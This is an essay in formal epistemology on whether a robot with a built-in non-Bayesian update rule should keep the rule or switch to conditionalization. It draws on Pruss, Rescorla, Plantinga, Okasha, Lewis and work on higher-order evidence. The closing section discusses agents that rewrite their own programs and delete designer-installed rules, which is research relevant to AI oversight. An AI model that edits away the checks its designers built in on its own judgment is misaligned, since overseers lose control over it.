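A designer might even prefer the robot with the built-in rule, despite its certain loss. Suppose the designer gives unicorns a 1% chance. A conditionalizing robot with the same prior as the first robot would also pay $10 for the conditional bet, but after heads it would refuse to sell for $5, keeping a bet the designer values at $1. The designer expects the conditionalizer to lose $4.50 per toss on average, while the robot with the built-in rule loses a certain $2.50. No bookmaker can guarantee a profit from the conditionalizer, but its prior leads it to overpay for the bet and then to refuse a sale that would recover some of the money.

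So the Dutch book is good evidence that the robot's prior and rule are inconsistent, but it gives little reason to replace the rule rather than the prior.

### What the norm of conditionalization requires

Perhaps the robot should switch to conditionalization because rationality requires it, whatever the consequences. That depends on exactly what rationality requires, and Rescorla argues in *On the Proper Formulation of Conditionalization* that philosophers usually state the requirement too loosely.

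In one of Rescorla's examples, someone looks at a vase and becomes certain that it is either blue or green, and at the same moment becomes 99% sure that it is green. They shouldn't conditionalize on "blue or green", because the look of the vase affected their credence in "green" directly. Rescorla therefore restricts the norm to cases where new certainty about which of several possibilities is true produces all the agent's other changes of credence.

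Many failures to conditionalize then don't violate the norm, which covers only responses to a new certainty. Someone who was certain last July that they ate granola for breakfast may have forgotten by this July. They haven't conditionalized, because conditionalizing can never lower a credence of 1. But forgetting isn't a response to a new certainty, so they haven't violated the norm.

One robot can therefore violate the norm while another with the same credences does not. Suppose a designer uses a radio link to lower a robot's credence in unicorns at the moment the coin lands. The robot's new credences don't all come from its certainty about heads, so the norm doesn't apply. The original robot has no such link. When it becomes certain of heads, its own rule lowers its credence in unicorns. That looks like a violation, because Rescorla holds that an agent violates the norm if it has a policy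 of shifting credence towards one possibility, without good evidence, whenever it becomes certain of a broader one.

Even then, the norm doesn't require the robot to adopt a credence of 0.1. Rescorla gives it what philosophers call wide scope, which means it forbids a combination of old credences, new certainty and new credences without specifying which of them to give up. For example, someone who starts with a high credence in a baseless conspiracy theory has no duty to believe whatever follows from it. And when a change of credence is defective, the new credences may still be reasonable. The robot can conclude that something went wrong between its prior and its posterior, but it might have started with too much confidence in unicorns.

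*Dutch Strategy Theorems for Conditionalization and Superconditionalization* (2018) instead states the norm as a requirement on the agent's present plan for responding to evidence. If the robot's program counts as its plan, then the robot is at fault before anyone tosses the coin. A robot that can't edit its program only predicts what it will do, as an insomniac predicts a bad night. If it can edit the program and chooses not to, it is harder to deny that the program is its plan.

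### Reasoning in the natural way

Pruss doesn't say outright what the robot should do. For human beings, he says the rational course is to keep our natural update rule, even if it isn't Bayesian: "We shouldn't redesign our nature." He calls this view natural law epistemology.

It is modeled on natural law ethics, where what is good for a creature depends on what kind of creature it is. Pruss suggests in his 2015 post that if sharks became rational, we wouldn't expect friendship to matter as much in a flourishing shark's life as it does in ours. Friendship and autonomy are both valuable but can conflict, and different kinds of creatures can properly balance them differently.

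Thinking involves a similar conflict, since, as William James observed, we want both to believe truths and to avoid falsehoods. We could get all the truths by believing everything or avoid all the errors by believing nothing, but we can't do both. James left each individual to decide how to balance the two aims, whereas Pruss thinks the balance should depend on what kind of being the agent is. In a Bayesian setting, the agent's kind determines this balance mainly through the prior, so some priors are natural for human beings and others are not.

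Brian Cutter, commenting on the 2015 post, added the example of reading faces. We see someone's expression and become confident that they are in a particular state of mind, though general principles of induction would hardly justify so much confidence. Intelligent space worms with very different behaviour would rightly be less confident about the same face. Pruss agreed.

We can turn this into an argument for keeping the robot's rule. A robot that switches to conditionalization still relies on a prior from the same designer who gave it the rule. The accuracy calculation, the drift and the Dutch book all depend on the robot's credence of 0.1 in unicorns. If the robot trusts its designer about that number without proof, it needs a reason to distrust the designer about the rule.

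The best reply is that a robot needs a prior but doesn't need a rule that conflicts with it. The designer supplied both, and the conflict between them gives the robot no neutral reason to favor either one.

Pruss raises the worry that an agent's natural way of reasoning might not lead to the truth. Eager generalisers could live in a disorderly world where every pattern they find is spurious, and cautious reasoners could live in an orderly one and keep missing its patterns. Enough evidence would eventually correct them, he adds, but we don't want to wait that long. His answer is that if God gave us our nature and placed us in this environment, we can reasonably expect the two to fit.

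Engineers made the robot, and it may know nothing about them. It also may not have a nature in the relevant sense. In the Aristotelian tradition behind natural law theory, a living thing has a nature of its own, while an artefact gets its purpose from whoever made it. If a robot's purpose comes from its designer, what it ought to do depends on what the designer wanted, which may have included checking its own reasoning.

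If the designer gave the robot the ability to examine and edit its habits, that ability is as much a part of how the robot naturally reasons as its response to heads. Telling the robot to follow its nature therefore doesn't settle whether it should keep the rule or correct it. People have the same difficulty, since we also naturally criticise our own habits of inference.

### Proper function and reliability

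Alvin Plantinga's proper functionalism (1993) also connects good belief with design. Plantinga uses "warrant" for whatever turns a true belief into knowledge. Roughly, a belief has warrant if it comes from faculties that are working properly, in the sort of environment they were designed for, according to a design plan that aims at truth and is good at achieving it.

These conditions explain why a robot's non-Bayesian rule could be a strength. If the designer knew there were no unicorns, wrote the rule to make the robot more accurate, and put the robot to work where unicorns don't exist, the robot is working as it should when it stays at 0.05. The robot doesn't have to know any of this. People form beliefs from memory and perception without being able to say how those faculties work, and most of us think those beliefs can still be knowledge.

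But Plantinga's conditions concern whether the robot's beliefs have warrant, not whether it should keep a rule it has begun to doubt. They also require that the relevant part of the design be aimed at truth. A patient with a serious illness may be more optimistic than the statistics support because optimism helps people recover. This optimism may be part of how the patient's mind is supposed to work, but the resulting belief lacks warrant because the optimism is aimed at recovery rather than truth.

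Reliabilists drop the requirement of design. Beddor judges a credence against the most reliable way of updating that the agent can use, so it matters how the agent arrived at the credence. Suppose two detectives have the same evidence against the butler. If one weighs it carefully and the other flips a coin, only the first is justified in believing the butler is guilty.

A robot that can't edit its built-in rule has no alternative, so the rule may be acceptable by default. Once the robot can edit itself, it could conditionalize instead, so the two options have to be compared. The built-in rule still does better where unicorns don't exist. Beddor's result that the ideal is to conditionalize the most reliable prior doesn't help a robot that lacks that prior.

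Noticing the habit could still undermine the robot's justification. Beddor discusses a museum visitor, Art, who sees a blue sculpture and believes that it is blue. The curator, who has confused it with another piece, tells him that it is a white sculpture under hidden blue lights. Art ignores her. His eyesight is reliable and his belief is true, but he isn't justified in keeping it, because he has disregarded good evidence against it.

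A robot that learned its rule was probably faulty and kept using it anyway would be in Art's position, even if the rule was excellent. But learning that a rule is non-Bayesian may not be like hearing from the curator. The robot needs some view about whether such rules usually come from knowledge or from carelessness.

### What natural selection would favour

Pruss draws the same parallel with evolution as with God. Evolution can "draw on" a great deal of information that no individual has, so it might have given us a better update rule than Bayesian updating. The philosopher Samir Okasha's *The Evolution of Bayesian Updating* (2012) seems to count against this. Okasha finds that the way of responding to signals that would leave an animal with the most offspring is the one a Bayesian would choose.

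His example is an animal looking for food where there may be snakes or leopards. The payoffs are numbers of offspring:

| | No predator (probability 1/2) | Snake (1/3) | Leopard (1/6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Climb a tree | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Flee | 6 | 1 | 2 |

The animal can learn from a signal whether a predator is near, but not which kind. An animal that ignores the signal and always stays put averages a payoff of 5. One that flees at every alarm is guaranteed a payoff of at least 1 and averages 5.67. A Bayesian works out that an alarm means a snake two times out of three, so it climbs, and averages 6.33.

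Okasha proves that, in general, no policy has a higher expected payoff than choosing, for each signal, the action with the highest expected payoff given that signal. As in Greaves and Wallace's proof, we can find the best response to each signal separately and add up the results.

The probabilities in this theorem, however, are the real frequencies of predators, not the animal's beliefs about them. Suppose an animal wrongly believes that leopards are twice as common as snakes. If it conditionalizes on the alarm, it expects 1.67 from fleeing and 1.33 from climbing, so it flees and averages 5.67. A second animal has the same mistaken belief but climbs a tree by reflex at every alarm, and it averages 6.33.

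If the second animal noticed that its reflex didn't fit its credences and trained itself to act on Bayesian updating instead, it would lose 0.67 offspring per outing. Pruss's robot is in the same position. Okasha's theorem and Pruss's suggestion are compatible, because selection favours behaviour that would suit a Bayesian who knew the true frequencies, and it can produce that behaviour in an animal whose own credences are poor.

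The theorem is also about actions. In *The Evolution of Bayesian Updating*, a policy is just a disposition to respond to each signal with some action, so an animal can have the best policy without calculating any probabilities. Okasha adds that the argument assumes evolutionary success depends only on expected number of offspring, which isn't always true.

IanS, commenting on Pruss's 2024 post, argued that we should respect our innate faculties because every one of our ancestors learned from experience well enough to survive to reproductive age. Pruss accepts this for matters that affected our ancestors' fitness, but thinks evolution gives us much less reason to trust our natural reasoning in modern physics or metaphysics. Another limit is that selection can build information into an animal's genes only if the environment doesn't change too fast.

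### Telling a wise habit from a defect

The case for keeping the rule holds only if the designer knew something relevant and wanted the robot to be accurate. A shopping robot, for example, might keep its credence in "the rival brand is better" at 0.05, whatever reviews it reads. Its maker may know that the reviews are fake, or may just want to sell more of its own products. The robot would notice the same failure to update in either case.

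Even a rule that worked well at first may no longer suit the place where the robot works. Okasha's animal should climb at an alarm as long as snakes make up more than 40% of the predators. If hunters removed most of the snakes, the animal would do worse by climbing than by fleeing, even though the reflex that served its ancestors would feel the same.

A robot's non-Bayesian habit might also be the result of damage. A reader of Pruss's 2015 post asked whether human sin might have twisted our rationality as well as the physical world, which would make it hard for us to understand how we were supposed to reason. The secular equivalent for a robot is a corrupted file. If the robot's rule has changed since it left the factory, the habit it notices isn't the one its designer chose, and neither Pruss nor Plantinga would want the robot to treat that habit as authoritative.

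The robot can't find out whether its habits are reliable just by consulting its own credences. Beddor discusses Jonathan Vogel's example of Roxanne, who has never tested her car's fuel gauge. Each day she reads "full", concludes that the tank is full, and notes that the gauge was right. At the end of the week she decides that the gauge must be reliable. She has learned nothing about its reliability, because she never checked the fuel level any other way.

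The robot risks doing the same thing. After heads, its credence in "heads and unicorns" is 0.05. Judging by that credence, it would conclude that its rule did well and that moving to 0.1 would have lost it an expected 2.5 points. But before the toss, it expected the rule to score 2.5 points worse after heads than conditionalizing would. Under a strictly proper score, an agent expects its current credence to be the most accurate, so the robot's verdict on its rule depends on whether it judges the rule before or after the toss.

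The robot's accuracy argument for switching is therefore weaker than it first looks. It has some force, because the robot has to decide before the toss and can only use the credences it has then. But it uses one part of the robot's design, the prior, to judge another. An independent check would have to come from outcomes or from information about who wrote the rule.

### More accurate, or more rational?

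Whether keeping the rule would be more accurate is a different question from whether it is rational for the robot to keep it. Three robots with the same prior and the same built-in rule illustrate the difference. A competent designer wrote the rule for the first because there are no unicorns where it works. The second works in a similar place but got its rule through a typing error. The third has the same history as the first, but someone has moved it to a place where unicorns exist in 20% of similar worlds. Each robot can only keep the rule or conditionalize its own prior.

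| | More accurate on average | What the robot's credences favour | Is the rule reliable enough, for a reliabilist? | Can the rule give warrant, for Plantinga? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent designer, no unicorns | Keeping the rule | Switching | Yes | Yes |
| Typing error, no unicorns | Keeping the rule | Switching | Yes | No |
| Competent designer, new environment | Conditionalizing | Switching | No | No |

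(The reliabilist answers assume that we test the rule in situations close to the robot's own. If we tested it in the conditions the designer had in mind, the third robot's rule would pass.)

The three robots may be unable to tell which of them they are. If they have the same evidence, anyone who thinks rationality depends on an agent's evidence will give them all the same advice. If that advice is based only on their credences about coins and unicorns, it will be to switch, and the first two robots will become less accurate by following it.

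A robot that gives up a good rule because everything it knows counts against the rule has made an unlucky but reasonable choice, and there is no paradox in that. Suppose a bottle contains medicine that would cure you, but someone has mislabelled it "poison". You would be better off drinking it, but doing so would be foolish given what the label says.

A reliabilist might excuse the unlucky robots, the third for keeping its rule and the first for abandoning it, even if neither choice was justified. Beddor mentions a similar response to a puzzle in which a demon makes someone's ordinary beliefs about the world false without their noticing. The victim has a good excuse for those beliefs, though perhaps not a justification. Excusing the robots is a sensible way to judge them afterwards, but it doesn't tell a robot which of the three it is, so it can't help the robot decide.

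Pruss could object that demanding a reason the robot can recognise assumes what he denies. If being rational just is reasoning in the way natural to one's kind, a robot needs no further reason to trust its rule, just as we need no proof that memory works before we rely on it. This is a serious reply for agents that have never had cause to question themselves. It is much weaker for a robot that has found a specific conflict between its rule and its prior, because both come from its nature and it can't follow both.

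The robot's knowledge of coins and unicorns therefore favours switching to Bayesian updating, though the argument depends on a prior that may itself be wrong. Keeping the rule would be reasonable only if the robot had some further belief about where the rule came from. If a designer knows there are no unicorns, tells the robot nothing about its origins and lets it edit its own program, the designer should expect the robot to remove the rule.

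## Treating the built-in habit as evidence

The robot can treat its habit as evidence, rather than simply switching to conditionalization or keeping its rule. Its designers built it to keep its credence in "heads and unicorns" at 0.05 after heads, perhaps because they knew something about unicorns. When the robot discovers the habit, it learns a fact about the world, and it can conditionalize on that fact just as it does on the result of the toss.

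A simple model shows how. (It is only an illustration, and Pruss doesn't propose it.) Let d be the robot's credence, given the evidence and the pull it feels, that the habit reflects its designers' knowledge. Let r be the habit's answer, and b the answer the robot gets by conditionalizing on the toss alone. If the robot would adopt r on learning that the designers' knowledge was behind the habit, and b on learning that it wasn't, its credence should be

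d × r + (1 − d) × b

With r = 0.05, b = 0.10 and d = 0.8, this is 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06. The formula follows from the probability axioms, so a robot that uses it is still conditionalizing, but on more evidence than the toss.

The model assumes that the robot should defer completely to designers who knew something. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, calls such an adviser a guru. Roughly, you should believe what you expect a guru would believe if they also had your extra evidence. If the robot has since found hoofprints its designers didn't know about, r should be higher than 0.05.

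The habit's answer may also differ from what the designers believed. If the robot knows that its designers could choose only between the two rules, it can infer that their credence in unicorns was below the break-even point of 0.075, but not how far below. Their credence might have been 0.01, for example.

The model also assumes that a habit with any other origin is no evidence about whether unicorns exist. That is reasonable if the habit came from a typing error, but wrong if the maker knew about unicorns and wanted to hide them from the robot, because the habit would then be evidence that they exist.

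If these assumptions hold, we can compare the robot's options by how much each adds to its expected penalty on the conjunction, which still has a weight of 1000:

| Credence after heads | Added penalty if the habit reflects knowledge | Added penalty if it doesn't | Average with d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (switch to conditionalizing on the toss alone) | 2.5 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 0.05 (keep the habit) | 0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
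| 0.06 (weigh the two) | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

The robot does best by weighing the two answers. If it must choose one rule outright, it should keep the habit whenever d is above 0.5. Switching looked better by its own credences in the earlier calculation only because that calculation left out the pull.

The robot should lower its credence in "unicorns exist" to 0.06 as well, which removes the incoherence that the built-in rule caused. It should do this as soon as it discovers the habit, even before the coin toss. Its credence in the conjunction is then 0.03 before the toss and either 0.06 or 0 afterwards, which satisfies the martingale condition. The bookmaker can no longer profit from the robot's inconsistency, because the robot would buy and sell the bet on unicorns at the same price, $6.

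The robot also gets evidence if it looks for a habit and doesn't find one. If it expected a 20% chance of finding the habit in its program, and finding it would lower its credence in unicorns from 0.10 to 0.06, then not finding it should raise that credence to 0.11.

### How the robot could estimate d

The robot could base its starting value for d on what it knows about how engineers made it. If its manufacturer has investigated 200 robots with odd habits of inference and traced half of the habits to something the designers knew, d might start at 0.5. For the habit to count as evidence, the designers must also have wanted the robot to be accurate, and the shopping robot's maker may not have wanted that.

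A record of past predictions can then raise or lower d. Suppose the robot has a similar habit on many other subjects, so that it often feels a pull towards 0.05 when conditionalizing would give 0.10. It has notes on 40 unrelated cases like this where someone later found out the answer, and the proposition was true in only one of them. Assume that the habits either all reflect knowledge, in which case 5% of such propositions are true, or are all mistakes, in which case 10% are. The record favours knowledge by a factor of

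(0.05 × 0.95³⁹) / (0.10 × 0.90³⁹) ≈ 4.1

Starting from even odds, the robot should raise d from 0.5 to about 0.80, the value in the example above.

Even four true propositions out of the 40 would have lowered d to 0.30. Each true proposition halves the odds that the habits reflect knowledge, and it takes about 13 false ones to offset that.

The robot can learn faster from tests where the two rules disagree strongly. If the habits do reflect knowledge, the robot would typically need about 180 cases to raise d from 0.5 to 0.95 when the rules give probabilities of 0.05 and 0.10, but only about eight when they give 0.10 and 0.50. It learns nothing about d from cases where the rules agree. Tests on other subjects help only if the habits have a common origin, since the designers may have known a lot about wet floors and nothing about unicorns.

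A poor record doesn't always mean that a rule is bad. If only 60% of the claims that people are 80% sure of turn out to be true, researchers often conclude that those people are irrationally overconfident. In *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, Dorst (2023) questions this inference, because we can expect even rational people to be miscalibrated in some situations. For example, a robot that reasons well could look overconfident if an engineer tested it on questions that earlier robots got wrong. If the earlier robots were conditionalizers, the test would also be biased in favour of the habit.

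### Can a rule vouch for itself?

The robot used conditionalization to calculate d from its record. Another robot might have a habit of counting only the last ten cases and get a different answer. It could check this habit against further records, but it would need a rule for weighing those records too.

David Lewis discusses this regress in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971). He defines an inductive method as a function that gives a degree of belief in each hypothesis for each body of evidence. We want to use the most accurate method, but we can only estimate each method's accuracy, and we need an inductive method to do that. Lewis compares this to a world where every consumer magazine publishes rankings of consumer magazines. Readers have to decide which magazine to trust before they can use the rankings.

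Lewis calls a method immodest if, by its own estimates, no rival is more accurate. He doesn't think this is enough to earn our trust, because "Immodesty is too easy to come by." His example, borrowed from Stephen Barker, is a fortune-teller who looks into her crystal ball to find out whether crystal-gazing is reliable and sees that it is.

Still, Lewis thinks a method has to be immodest before we can reasonably adopt it. Anyone who trusts a method that rates a rival more highly should switch to the rival. So he regards immodesty as necessary for stable trust, but not sufficient.

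Lewis applied this to a family of methods that Rudolf Carnap had studied, to see how many it rules out. Suppose a robot is predicting whether the next crate will be red. It adds some imaginary crates, half of them red, to the crates it has seen, and uses the overall proportion of red ones as its credence. The number of imaginary crates, which Carnap called λ (lambda), measures how cautious the robot is. After three red crates in a row, its credence that the next will be red is 7/11, or 0.64, if λ is 8, and 4/5 if λ is 2, while if λ is 0 it is certain that the next will be red.

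Using one of Carnap's measures of accuracy, Lewis proved that exactly one value of λ is immodest on any given evidence. This would settle which method to use, but the value is 0 whenever the robot has seen no crates or only crates of one colour. With λ at 0, a robot that saw a single red crate would become certain that the next one was red. Lewis thought this was clearly unreasonable and preferred to reject the measure of accuracy.

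Stephen Spielman then proposed that an estimate of accuracy should ignore circumstances that the evidence has ruled out. Lewis (1974) says in *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty* that Spielman proved that with this change, every value of λ is immodest on any evidence. A robot that hardly learns from crates and one that learns quickly then both pass the test, so the test can't help a designer choose between them.

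A rule therefore gains very little support from passing Lewis's test. If it fails, the robot has a reason to stop relying on it, but the rule may still be accurate. For example, the unicorn habit fails before the toss because the robot's own credences favour conditionalizing, yet the habit is more accurate wherever there are no unicorns. Jennifer Rose Carr suggests that an agent could even be rationally modest about its own credences, if philosophers stopped treating the choice of credences as a choice between consequences.

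Elga (2010) argues in *How to Disagree about How to Disagree* that a fundamental method can't coherently recommend a rival. He imagines that *Consumer Reports* ranks itself the best consumer magazine every year. A reader complains that the editors are rigorous about toasters and cars but make an exception for themselves. The editors can reply that consistency requires this ranking. If they told readers to buy only toaster X and also to follow a rival magazine that recommended buying only toaster Y, nobody could take all their advice.

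Elga's argument applies to whatever method the robot uses to judge all its other methods. The robot's response to heads doesn't have to be part of that method, since the robot can evaluate the habit by conditionalizing on a record of outcomes. It can also defer to its designers about unicorns without contradicting itself, because applying its own method to what it knows about the designers leads it to defer.

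The robot may still have trouble if an engineer it trusts says its method of weighing habits is faulty. If it uses the method to weigh this warning, it may stop relying on the method. But then it loses its original reason to heed the warning, so it might start using the method again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* describes the same loop for people who doubt their own principles of reasoning. Elga would exempt the fundamental principle from this kind of doubt. David Christensen would instead have the agent keep following a correct principle while doubting it, and accepts that the agent will then hold beliefs it considers probably irrational.

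If some rule has to be exempt from doubt, why not the one the robot started with? Maria Lasonen-Aarnio raises this problem for ordinary rules of evidence, and concludes that doubts about our own reasoning don't defeat those rules. The robot has a good reason not to exempt its response to heads, because that response conflicts with its prior and the robot can independently test similar responses. It has no independent way to test the method it uses to evaluate everything else.

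### When the robot doubts its own reasoning

So far, the robot has treated its habit as evidence about unicorns, but the habit could also be a symptom of bad reasoning. Philosophers call evidence about how well an agent reasons higher-order evidence. In a standard example, Aisha is flying a small plane and wants to know whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She knows that her dials and maps support one answer to degree 0.99, and she correctly calculates that she has enough. Then she realises that at her altitude, a lack of oxygen may be impairing her reasoning. Pilots who do these calculations at this altitude get the right answer only half the time.

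Calibrationists think Aisha's credence should match her expected reliability, so it should fall to 0.5. Steadfasters think it should stay at 0.99, because the state of her brain has nothing to do with how much fuel is in the tank.

Someone on the ground with the same readings could ignore Aisha's lack of oxygen. But if the robot's habit reflects its designers' knowledge, anyone who learned about the habit would have a reason to think unicorns less likely.

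An agent can also be unreliable without being irrational. Ye's *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism* illustrates this distinction with a doctor who interprets test results perfectly but makes a poor diagnosis because they haven't collected enough evidence. A robot that conditionalizes is like this doctor if its designers knew much more about unicorns than they put into its prior.

Schoenfield (2018), in *An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence*, argues that steadfasting is the better plan to follow, but calibrating is the better plan to make. Suppose Aisha is choosing a plan the day before her flight. If she were sure to carry it out correctly, she would expect a Brier penalty of about 0.01 from steadfasting and 0.25 from calibrating. But if she plans to steadfast and loses oxygen, she will end up 99% confident in the wrong answer half the time. Planning to steadfast therefore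 has an expected penalty of 0.49, compared with 0.25 for planning to calibrate.

Schoenfield compares this to planning a holiday. A trip to the moon would be more exciting than camping, but anyone who plans a moon trip will probably end up staying home.

Conditionalizing would make Aisha a steadfaster, because supposing the day before her flight that she will be short of oxygen doesn't change how strongly she thinks the dials would support a conclusion. If Schoenfield is right, an agent can have a reason to plan to depart from conditionalization even without being given any special knowledge.

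The same distinction can be a reason for the robot to keep its habit. According to its prior, conditionalizing on the toss would save it 2.5 points after heads. But suppose its arithmetic is unreliable, and it sometimes adopts a credence of 0.30 when it means to adopt 0.10. It loses 40 points each time this happens. If it makes this mistake more than once in 16 attempts, it should expect to do worse by planning to conditionalize than by keeping the habit, whether or not its designers knew anything about unicorns.

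In *Best Laid Plans*, Topey disagrees with Schoenfield. He argues that any update procedure with the highest expected accuracy as a plan to follow is guaranteed to have the highest expected accuracy as a plan to make. They disagree about how accuracy is connected to rationality. Whichever of them is right, an engineer deciding whether to let a robot with faulty arithmetic rewrite itself would have to allow for the robot's mistakes.

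Other philosophers would let the robot keep a credence of 0.10, because its evidence about the coin and unicorns supports it, while also believing that it probably reasoned badly. In *Respecting All The Evidence*, Sliwa and Horowitz point out that this combination looks irrational. Horowitz has also argued that an agent like this could give itself an excellent track record. Each time, Aisha could note that she had reached the conclusion she still believed, and eventually decide that she had never been short of oxygen, much as Roxanne came to trust her fuel gauge.

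Calibrationism also has a problem with base rates. Isaacs (2021) argues in *The Fallacy of Calibrationism* that it relies on the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of ignoring how common something is when interpreting evidence for it. If 95% of planes like Aisha's set off with enough fuel, and her calculation is no better than a coin flip, her credence should be 0.95 instead of 0.5.

The robot could make this mistake when it estimates d. Suppose only 10% of odd habits reflect designers' knowledge. The robot inspects its program and judges that its own habit does, and such judgements are right 80% of the time, whatever the habit's true origin. A calibrationist robot would set d at 0.8. But if it inspected 100 odd habits, it would correctly pick out eight of the ten that reflect knowledge and wrongly pick out 18 of the other 90. Only eight of the 26 habits it picked out would reflect knowledge,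 so d should be about 0.31.

Schoenfield's argument for calibrating compares only plans that give the same credence to whichever conclusion the agent reaches. If the robot can also take base rates into account, calibrating is no longer the best plan to make. Over the 100 habits, a calibrating robot would have an average Brier penalty of 0.16 for its credences about where each habit came from. Skipping the inspections and always using the base rate would lower the penalty to 0.09, and combining the inspections with the base rate would lower it to about 0.075.

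The mistake would also change what the robot does about unicorns. With d at 0.8 instead of 0.31, it would adopt a credence of 0.06 when it should adopt about 0.085. If it had to choose one rule, it would keep the habit when it should switch.

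## Agents that can rewrite themselves

An agent that wrongly decides a built-in rule is worthless can reconsider later, but only if it still has the rule. An agent that can edit its own program may have deleted the rule by then. A designer who wants a built-in rule to last therefore needs to know which rules an agent would keep if it could change them.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) offers a simple model of agents that can rewrite themselves. It defines an agent as trusting its later self if the agent wouldn't choose to modify that self when given the chance.

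### When an agent leaves itself alone

In the model, a policy is a set of pairs, each linking an observation to the action the agent takes in response. The agent's memory counts as part of the observation. Some actions are self-modifying, meaning they force particular pairs into the policy. The unicorn robot's policy contains the pair "sees heads, adopts credence 0.05 in 'heads and unicorns'". Before the toss, the robot might be able to change the credence in that pair to 0.10.

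Each self-modifying action has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but changes nothing, such as a robot pretending to alter its circuits with a soldering iron. If we replace every edit in a policy with its counterpart and write the edited responses in directly, we get what Demski and colleagues call the effective policy, which produces the same outward behaviour without any editing. A robot that rewrites itself and then adopts 0.10 has the same effective policy as one that was programmed with 0.10 from the start and only pretended to rewrite itself.

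Their first result is about an agent that uses its prior to compare whole policies and picks the one with the highest expected utility. They assume that an agent's success depends only on its effective policy, and not on how it thinks. Every policy that includes edits then has an equally good alternative without them, so the agent never strictly prefers to edit itself. (It may be indifferent, though, and the theorem doesn't stop an indifferent agent from editing.)

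This agent makes one enormous choice at the start, so it never has to rely on a later self whose decisions it can't foresee. A more realistic agent works out its response to each observation separately, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks it to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second try, and asks again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other self to press red, it will press red too, and it could gain by rewriting itself to press green both times.

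The second result assumes that such cases don't arise. In the third, the agent doesn't have to know what it will do later, only that it will take whichever action its decision rule favours. But the third result has other strong assumptions. An edit may change only one response and may not cause further edits. The agent must also value its later choice at least as highly as if it already knew the best action, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

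They call these results "mathematical sketches" and say such theorems are a long way from practical advice. Edits to a neural network, for example, are unlikely to change only one response. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent that edits its own network. One small change to a single layer altered the agent's whole policy.

### Why edits tend towards conditionalization

All three theorems start with an agent that chooses its own responses by calculating expected utility, but the unicorn robot's designers installed its response to heads. By the robot's own credences, rewriting that response would save it an average of 1.25 points per toss, which gives it a reason to make the change.

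Greaves and Wallace's theorem implies that once the robot conditionalizes on its present credences, it expects no further edit to help, so it stops editing itself.

An agent with a terrible prior would be just as content with it. If Ira's designer had given him an inductive rule to make up for his counterinductive prior, he would remove the rule and then see no reason to change anything else.

The theorem is about accuracy, and an agent that cares about other things may edit itself differently. In a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, a plan to pay is worth $45 on average, but once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $10. An agent that acts on its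 updated credences would therefore refuse, and would gain by rewriting itself before the toss so that it pays. The rewritten agent could still become certain of heads when it sees heads, because the edit changes only how it acts.

No such complication arises when the robot's only aim is accuracy, because its response to heads affects its score only if the coin lands heads. It switches to conditionalizing on its present prior, and the designers' knowledge is lost. Suppose the designers have credence 0.01 in unicorns. The robot's prior is 0.10, so the only trace of what they knew was its odd response to heads. The last column below gives the penalty that the designers expect each robot to add on the conjunction, compared with a robot that shared their own credence:

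| What the robot does | Credence in "heads and unicorns" after heads | Added penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the built-in rule | 0.05 | 1.6 |
| Switches to conditionalizing on its present prior | 0.10 | 8.1 |
| Treats the habit as evidence, with d = 0.8, then switches | 0.06 | 2.5 |
| Learns the designers' credence, then switches | 0.01 | 0 |

Switching straight away loses 6.5 points after heads, while switching after using the habit as evidence loses only 0.9. So a robot that is going to delete a rule should first consider what it might learn from the rule. It should also keep a copy and go on recording what the old rule would have predicted. Otherwise it can't build the track record it needs to find out whether its habits reflect knowledge.

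The timing of the edit matters too. If the robot waits to edit itself until it has seen heads, the built-in rule will already have left it incoherent. It then has to choose 0.10 or 0.05 as its credence in unicorns before it can conditionalize on anything else. If it chooses 0.05, it keeps some of the designers' knowledge by luck.

### What would make a non-Bayesian rule trustworthy?

The robot wants to delete its rule because, given its present credences, it doesn't endorse the credences the rule will give it. An agent can avoid this conflict without conditionalizing. Some researchers have looked for looser conditions, mostly for agents that change their credences by thinking longer rather than by observing anything new.

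*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims before it can prove or refute them. The paper treats these probabilities as market prices. Roughly, no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited amount.

If the algorithm has no quick way to predict extremely distant digits of π, it learns to give a probability of 0.1 to the claim that a particular one is a 7. Much later it finishes calculating the digit, and the probability goes to 0 or 1. The algorithm changed its belief without observing anything, but the change it should have expected beforehand was still zero on average, since a 10% chance of moving to 1 and a 90% chance of moving to 0 average out to 0.1.

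The self-trust condition is stronger. It requires the algorithm to already be at least about 95% confident of a claim, on the supposition that it will later be more than 95% confident of it. This is an approximate version of Reflection, which the unicorn robot violates.

Self-trust can't be exact, because some claims are about the agent's own credences. An example is the claim "On Friday, this robot's credence in this very claim will be below 0.5". If the robot learned that its Friday credence would be exactly 0.4, it would know the claim was true, so it should have credence 1, not 0.4. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) therefore states the self-trust condition for an agent that knows its later beliefs only to limited precision.

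These guarantees apply in the long run. Demski and colleagues point out that such an algorithm's early beliefs can be almost anything, so the guarantees offer little assurance about a robot that has just left the factory. Even in the long run, a good rule can have a poor calibration record. Suppose unpredictable claims come in blocks of 10, then 100, then 1,000, and the claims in each block are either all true or all false. A reasoner who can't predict the blocks should give each claim a probability of 0.5. But an inspector who checked near the end of a long block of true claims would find that almost all the claims given 0.5 so far were true.

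The updates may also be Bayesian when described another way. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat modified the method so that each day's change amounts to conditionalizing on a statement that lists all of the next day's credences. Demski and colleagues consider this construction incomplete because it leaves too much freedom in what the agent expects its next list to be.

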